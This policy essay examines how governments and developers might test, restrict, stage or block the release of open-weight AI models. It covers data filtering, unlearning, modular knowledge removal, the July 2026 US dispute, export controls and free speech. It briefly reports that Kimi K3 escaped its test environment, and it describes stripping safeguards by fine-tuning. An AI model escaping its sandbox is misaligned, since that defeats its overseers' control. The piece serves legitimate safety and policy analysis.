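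The other 36 were not necessarily dangerous, since a weak model may be harmless however little its developer tests it. But a law requiring such tests would change what most developers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls worst-case testing uncommon and adds that researchers do not yet know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behavior under realistic tampering. A legal standard would therefore have to specify a minimum effort, such as a budget for fine-tuning, instead of requiring proof that nobody could make the model behave worse.

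### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Safeguards outside the model are easy to remove, so developers of open-weight models have good reason to build protection into the weights. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns most of what it knows. Someone who later removes the model's refusals then can't get that material from it, because the model was never trained on it.

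In studies cited by Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered text resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to repair after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper estimates the improvement at about tenfold. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents.

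Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best for removing whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. The details of the filtering also matter, since one attempt had little effect on gpt-oss. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

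Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology. A model can program very well without knowing how to grow a virus, but finding a security flaw and fixing it take much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two skills. Filtering therefore looks most useful against biological misuse, which has the worst possible outcome, and least useful against hacking, which has developed fastest.

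Filtering also limits only what the model knows when it is released. A user can give it the missing documents or connect it to a search engine. An attacker would still have to know which documents to look for, which offers some protection against a beginner but little against a trained biologist.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

If a model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try to make it forget, which is called unlearning. The developer can also train the model to resist later fine-tuning that would restore the knowledge. Researchers measure this resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples.

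Even the best methods withstand only a little fine-tuning. Casper said in 2025 that they lasted a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. The *Singapore Consensus* gives several hundred for the leading unlearning methods. An ordinary fine-tuning job can easily run longer. Tse and colleagues report that in some tests, training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored the model's knowledge of it, which suggests that unlearning had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

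Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might protect the public less than it appears to. Suppose a new method raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $300 to $30,000 (both figures are invented). That would stop almost everyone, but a single team that paid could post the modified model for everyone else. Tamper resistance has to stop the most determined person who is willing to share, and that person may see the difficulty as a challenge.

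Making safeguards harder to remove can still give defenders more time. If removal took three months instead of an afternoon, defenders would have three more months to prepare, about half of the current capability lag.

### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A newer approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but keeps most of that knowledge in a part that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a method called GRAM. It adds several small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject, and works roughly as follows:

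1. The developer labels the training text by subject.
2. When the model reads a text on virology, training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared part of the model only some of the time.
3. When the model reads ordinary text, training adjusts the shared part, occasionally with one of the modules switched on so that the model works well either way.
4. After training, the developer deletes or switches off any module that a particular group of users should not have.

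Roland and colleagues used a method called GRAM to train models with deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the deleted knowledge was much harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning. GRAM needed only one training run to produce five versions with different abilities, compared with five runs for filtering.

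GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing, as many would be in practice. With only half of the text labeled, the filtered models predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. That 60% is far from zero, but it does not mean that the model knew 60% of virology, because general skill with language helps a model predict the wording of any scientific paper.

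The researchers tested resistance fairly gently, fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from the excluded subject. They expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power could recover part of the ability even from a filtered model. Another of their experiments supports this. When they fine-tuned a model that had never seen the excluded subjects on one of them, its results were close to those of a model trained on that subject throughout. The text for each subject amounted to about 0.25% of the general training text. An attacker might therefore be able to teach a model what its developer left out, although assembling the right material takes some expertise.

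The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. GRAM separated permitted from forbidden subjects better as the models grew, but Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, has not tested it at frontier scale or used it in Claude. Anthropic also cautions that the experiments measured how well models predicted text rather than how well they performed real tasks, and that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate.

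Developers have to plan for GRAM before training starts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar method, REX, for existing models built from many smaller networks, called experts. REX adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and removes them before release.

A company that wants to publish only a harmless version may not need modules, since filtering would do. Modules suit a company that wants to publish a limited version and host a complete one for vetted laboratories. This would let vaccine researchers keep a useful tool without giving it to everyone. Such methods benefit the public more than they benefit the company that pays to develop them, which is a good argument for public funding. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to make safer open-weight models a national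 priority.

### Opening a model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible, by staging the release. It gives access first to a few people, then to more, and publishes the weights last. The earlier stages can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing the safety evaluations. Kimi K3's hosted stage was planned to last less than two weeks, which was long enough for government tests but too short for a hospital to replace its software.

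In a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose keeping open release for most models but limiting some to an intermediate stage of release. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without obtaining the weights.

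The sandbox is the safer of the two because its users have no copy to leak, but it is less useful for research that requires changing the model freely. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to pay for and staff these arrangements, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They want AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and tests, so that one company cannot publish what another has judged too dangerous.

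### A model at parity with the frontier

Tse and colleagues scale the duties to how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models:

| Position | Duties |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive testing before release, an independent audit, continuous monitoring afterward |
| At parity | Standardized tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-governance |

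A separate judgment then puts the model in one of three zones. A green model may be published, a yellow one gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it.

They attach no numbers to the three positions, so a developer has some freedom in choosing one. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Either might count as below the frontier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking. A sensible scheme would judge each field separately and apply the strictest result.

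In an entirely invented example, a company finishes a model that averages 28 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, the same as the best closed model. The company filtered virology out of the training text, and the model is far behind the best closed model in biology.

At first the open-weight model seems to be at parity in hacking, so it needs only standardized tests. Those tests include fine-tuning, after which it averages 30 steps. The closed model might also reach 30 if it were fine-tuned for hacking, but its developer would not let an attacker do that. The open-weight model is therefore more dangerous to a potential target such as a hospital, and the company should treat it as above the frontier and pay for an independent audit.

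The auditors agree that the model crosses no red line, but they find that it can exploit 200 unpatched flaws in common software, which puts it in the yellow zone. The company gives the model to security firms for three months, and software makers patch 180 of the flaws. Meanwhile, paying customers use the model through an API that blocks attacks.

The company now wants to publish the weights. A staged release alone does not make a yellow model green, because publishing the weights ends the restrictions that made the risk tolerable. Under the framework, a green model's risk must be broadly acceptable even after attackers modify it. The company has to test again, this time counting how many organizations have installed the repairs. If most have, the same model may now be safe enough to publish, since Tse and colleagues let the threshold depend on how well society can withstand an attack. If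 few have, the company can wait, try to remove the hacking ability, or keep the model hosted.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still post the test results and a guard model with them, report the incidents it hears about, and release corrected versions. It cannot carry out continuous monitoring, the last duty that Tse and colleagues' scheme sets for models above the frontier. They themselves describe monitoring after an open release as underdeveloped, yet their scheme relies on it most for the models where its failure would matter most. It would be safer to require more evidence before publication than to rely on monitoring afterward.

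Like the EU's systemic-risk tier, the scheme uses a relative standard. If a new closed model averaged 32 steps, the company's model could fall to parity without becoming less dangerous. This is less of a problem here than in EU law, because the model's position affects only how much testing it needs, and whether the company should publish it depends on the zone.

### If safeguards can be removed, why test?

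MacCarthy rejects the objection that testing is pointless if safeguards can be removed, but describes a demonstration that seems to support that objection. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told an open-weight model without safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered.

The demonstration is alarming, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have helped, which is what a regulator most needs to know. A model can stop refusing requests and still give advice that fails in the laboratory. Testing the model without its safeguards can help settle whether its advice would work.

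The objection is correct about refusal tests, since a high refusal rate is almost no evidence that a published model is safe from deliberate misuse. Testing a model's abilities can still be useful, because the result can determine whether the developer publishes the model, in which version and when.

An invented example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models, each of which would bring $50 million in benefits. Ten of them would also each cause $500 million in harm once attackers had removed the safeguards. Publishing all 100 would bring $5 billion in benefits and $5 billion in harm, so the net gain would be zero, the same as publishing none.

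Now suppose a test identifies seven of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless ones. If developers publish only the 84 models that pass, the benefits are $4.2 billion and the harm is $1.5 billion. The net gain is $2.7 billion, even though the test misses three dangerous models and doesn't make any safeguard harder to remove.

All of that gain comes from the 16 models that developers hold back. If they published those models anyway, the test would give defenders some warning but would not prevent the release of any dangerous model.

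## When a release may be blocked, and whether a block works

A developer that finds its own model too dangerous can withhold the weights. If the developer wants to publish anyway, only a government can stop it, and a test before release is of little use unless the government can act on the result. In July 2026, American officials considered restrictions based on where a model came from instead of how it did in a test.

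### The dispute of July 2026

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a license to supply them. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation stopped these plans and two others. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that White House adviser Michael Kratsios suggested in August 2025 that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models.

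On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall (ifeng's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026)). Four days later, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived the push for a ban. One source said leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

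Kratsios then accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Both objected to covert copying, not to open weights as such. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could become the basis for action against Chinese companies alone. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

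On July 24, Huang published the industry letter in defense of open weights. It had 25 signatories at first, and a version on Microsoft's website listed more, including OpenAI. Buytaert later counted over 230. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

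Anthropic did not sign. On July 27, it published the reply in which Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban. He wrote that Anthropic wanted the government to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

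Nearly everyone involved had a financial interest. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other people's models, want those models to be cheap. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes New York Times reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That reporting is compatible with Amodei's denial, since he openly supports restrictions on chips and distillation, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's signature.

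By August, the administration had backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-November, it still had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

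### Category, country or test result

People used the word "ban" for rules that would do quite different things.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights | Publishing any weights | Every developer, however weak its model | Misuse of private copies |
| Ban Chinese models in business | The developer's country | American companies | Dependence on China, hidden flaws, unfair copying |
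| Bar a model that fails a safety test | Measured ability or behavior | The developer of that model | Catastrophic misuse and accidents |

The letter mostly argues against banning open weights, and Amodei and MacCarthy also oppose a ban. A ban would treat a model that diagnoses plant diseases like one that can break into a bank.

Amodei objects to banning businesses from using Chinese models because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies, so the ban would miss them. He is right about deliberate misuse, but he also worries about models that behave in unintended ways, and a law-abiding company can run one of those. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system. A business ban would reduce accidents with Chinese models but do nothing about similar faults in American ones, which a safety test could catch.

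The main disagreement is over what should happen to models that fail a test. MacCarthy thinks reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban those models. In his statement, Amodei calls for mandatory tests but doesn't specify the consequences of failing. In its letter, NVIDIA favors protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A strict reading would rule out blocking a model until it had caused harm, which is reasonable for fraud but too late for a model that could help start a pandemic.

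### Buytaert's test

Buytaert, who considers himself firmly in the open-weights camp, would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions was yes:

1. Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of shifting access to another country or another website?

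He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this point, but he thought one eventually would.

Suppose an American company wants to publish a model today that hacks as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and is no better at biology. The new model would fail both questions, because anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro and do the same damage. The government should let the company publish, even if officials wish Moonshot had not released its model.

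Kimi K3.1 Pro was a harder case in October, before Moonshot published its weights. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was about as good at hacking, but Anthropic restricts who can use it, so most attackers could not have switched to it. Better hacking might count as catastrophic if it let attackers shut down a country's hospitals, but not if it only let them steal a retailer's customer list. Whether a block would have worked depended on which government imposed it. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, whereas the US government could only have tried to keep Americans from downloading the weights.

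Suppose a hypothetical model has far greater biological ability, and 50 people try to start a pandemic each year. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with existing tools and would have a 1 in 100 chance with the new model. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.005 a year to 0.5. If this estimate rests on good laboratory evidence, the answer to the first question is clearly yes.

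A block can work even if it is temporary and some attackers get the model anyway. Suppose another developer will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, and half the attackers get a stolen copy of the first model in the meantime. Blocking the first release still prevents about 0.12 attacks on average. If each attack would kill 100,000 people, that is about 12,000 expected lives saved. This calculation assumes that attackers do not wait for the second model. Even if some do, delay helps when defenses such as a vaccine are being developed, because it shortens the period when the model is available but the vaccine is not.

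The test's weak point is that it requires clear evidence. The largest laboratory trial of novices was inconclusive about whether models helped them, and a similar trial of a new model might be too. Buytaert would then default to publication. But a release, unlike a block, cannot be undone, so it seems reasonable to require less evidence for a short delay for testing than for a permanent ban, provided that the delay ends on a fixed date unless the tests find something.

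### Where a government can intervene

A government can best enforce a block against the developer before it publishes the weights. At that point, only one or a few copies exist, and the company has an address and assets. After publication, the government has to work through other people.

Repositories such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but the AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says that published weights spread around the world "in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate users. Peng exaggerates somewhat for the largest models. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes. A data center with a 10-gigabit connection could download it in about 19 minutes, but a household with a 100-megabit connection would need 31 hours. Still, a few people with fast connections are enough to keep copies in circulation, so a takedown on the second day would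 be too late to make the model disappear.

Cloud companies are a better place to intervene, because running a model is harder than storing its weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most criminals would have to rent it. The White House discussed forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the Chinese developers. That alone would not stop a customer from loading downloaded weights onto a rented machine, and the cloud company may not notice. A criminal could also rent machines abroad or use a smaller model.

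A ban on Chinese models would be hard to define even for business users, who are the easiest to reach and the least likely to be dangerous. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, and a regulator would have to decide how much further training makes such a model American. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which protects customer data but would not satisfy a rule based on origin. The difficulty extends to the US government, since one of its websites used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

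Chip controls work much earlier, by making powerful models harder to train. Amodei favors them mainly because he fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not they publish it. He also expects them to reduce misuse somewhat, since fewer dangerous models would appear beyond the reach of American law. But chip controls do not distinguish dangerous models from others, and they may encourage open release. Webster explains that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users while also training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other people run the models on their own hardware.

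Stopping distillation might slow foreign developers, though perhaps not by much. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance, and that Nathan Lambert thinks the importance of distillation is overstated. Sanctions would hurt a company with American customers or suppliers, but they would not remove model weights the company had already released.

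### The comparison with gun bans

MacCarthy compares Peng's objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments have banned guns anyway and made the public much safer. They also ban child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement, even though some people ignore the law. He expects a ban on dangerous models to push them onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go.

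The comparison shows that a law can be worth having even if some criminals evade it, but a ban on weights may not work as well as a ban on guns, because weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free. His other examples are closer because they also concern files. Pirated films remain easy to find, while images of child abuse are harder to come across by accident, partly because large websites automatically check uploads against known copies. Those websites could check for a banned model in the same way, but a little fine-tuning would change the file enough that it no longer matched exactly.

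Peng's objection is incomplete too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a banned model has 1 million lawful users and 1,000 criminal ones, and that the ban stops 99% of the lawful users and 60% of the criminals. If each lawful user it stops loses $500 a year by having to use something worse, they lose $495 million a year in total. The ban is worthwhile if the 600 criminals it stops would have done more than $825,000 of harm each a year. That is unlikely for petty fraud but plausible for attacks on hospitals, and stopping a single person from using a biological weapon could justify the whole cost.

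The two writers also focus on different stages of a release. Rapid copying is a strong objection to banning a model after release, but it doesn't weaken the case for stopping the developer beforehand. MacCarthy wants reviews before release, so his case would be stronger if it relied less on measures taken afterward. He concedes that the main gap is offshore, where American law cannot easily reach the developer, the computers or the customer.

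### What export controls reach

American law has mostly used export controls for purposes other than blocking a release. The controls might seem suited to blocking one, because publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country at once.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed the first American controls on exporting model weights. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Nobody could export these models' weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a favored group of countries could store the weights, and only in data centers with strict security.

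The rule exempted published weights. A company would therefore have needed permission to send a model to one laboratory in Beijing, but not to post the same file online for anyone in China to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this as a large gap. The rule left developers free to publish new weights, even though a control could have worked only at the point of publication. Exempting weights that were already public made sense, because no exporter was left to control. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

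The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went much further with closed models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to maintain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

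The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the directive is novel in treating the model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad types a question and gets an answer. The weights stay on the company's computers. Sending someone the weights looks much more like an ordinary export, so a similar order against an American company about to publish a dangerous model's weights might have a stronger legal basis.

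Export controls would still be an awkward tool. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can reduce the risks only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. An article in Just Security adds that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. For example, a license condition that keeps a model from foreigners does not protect a hospital in Ohio from an attacker in Texas. A law on dangerous releases would address both domestic and foreign misuse without treating the problem as one of foreign trade.

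### Weights and free speech

An American ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. If courts regard weights as speech, they may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

One essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to this protection because developers make them from human expression to model human expression. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) emphasizes the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and developers' editorial choices about training data and guardrails. The right to receive information matters particularly for Chinese models, because Americans who want to read what Moonshot's model writes have First Amendment rights even if Moonshot, in China, does not. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down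 a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it.

Rozenshtein (2024) disagrees in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, which helped it gain protection in the encryption cases. Hardly anyone can read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights, which work mainly as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein seems to have the better view of why people download weights. A court might still protect publication that has an expressive purpose, such as when a researcher releases a model to support a scientific claim.

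Even if weights are not speech, a ban on releasing them could fail because of how officials apply it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A prior restraint stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterward, and American courts are especially suspicious of it. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge.

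*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building protections of this kind into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. These protections also make sense because a small developer cannot wait a year for an answer, and because a deadline and review by a judge would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. A ban on every open-weight model would be the hardest restriction to defend as narrowly tailored, and a block on one model, based on a published test for mass-casualty weapons, would be much easier to defend.

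### China's position

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing has more direct power over their release than Washington does. Webster writes that the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from publishing weights. He infers that it did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

China also gains from openness, because open models win it goodwill and customers abroad, help its start-ups attract investors, and put pressure on American competitors' prices. In a speech on July 17, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks some observers overlooked these other requests when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights.

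Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. Chinese internet platforms verify and watch their users closely, and a dissident with a private model would still have to reach people through them. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason. Earlier that month, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) had reported that officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

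On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and APIs (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Some exporters had to register immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a social media account linked to state television (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

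Beijing proposed to oversee the transfer of weights and leave hosted access alone, almost the reverse of what Washington had done in June. The Chinese draft targets the right point for preventing catastrophic misuse, since a company can cut off a hosted user but cannot take back a file. How much protection it provides depends on whether officials ever refuse a license. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the release of open models, though it is not doing so now. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

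The two countries could reach an agreement, but it would have to be narrow. In September, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. MacCarthy points out their police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centers. Amodei thinks safety testing must be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

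Biology is the most promising subject for an agreement, because a pandemic that began with a Chinese model could easily kill people in China. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since each government might hope that the other would suffer more. Unlike most arms control agreements, an agreement not to publish certain models would not need inspectors to search for violations, because any violation would be public. But by then the harm would be irreversible, so the agreement would also have to require testing before release, and each country would have to trust the other's testers or have its own testers take part.

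### What a block costs

Blocking releases can concentrate power. If only models behind a login page are legal, a few companies decide who may use the best AI, for what purposes and at what price. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. Exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes, would spare most small developers, but not a small company that built a very capable model, which is the competitor the largest companies have most reason to fear.

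A block would also deprive defenders of tools. Uren reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in to analyze more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions in hours instead of the usual days. A government that blocks a model for its hacking ability should therefore ensure that victims can quickly get equivalent help from a closed model.

Restricting only American developers could increase dependence on Chinese ones. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups in other countries to use Chinese models. Restrictions on closed models can have a similar effect. After the June directive, former Commerce Department official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier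 models (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)).

Americans already use Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Beijing cannot disable weights that Americans have already downloaded, but it could block the release of the next version. A company that had built its products around a Chinese model such as Kimi would then have to switch to another model or fall behind. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own machines.

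These harms are much larger for a ban on a whole category or country than for a block on one model. If the government blocked the hypothetical biology model, hospitals and start-ups could still download dozens of others, and vetted researchers could use the blocked one as a hosted service. The harms would grow if officials began to block models for ordinary hacking ability. Almost every new frontier model would qualify, so the blocks on single models would become the category ban that Amodei and the letter's signatories both oppose.
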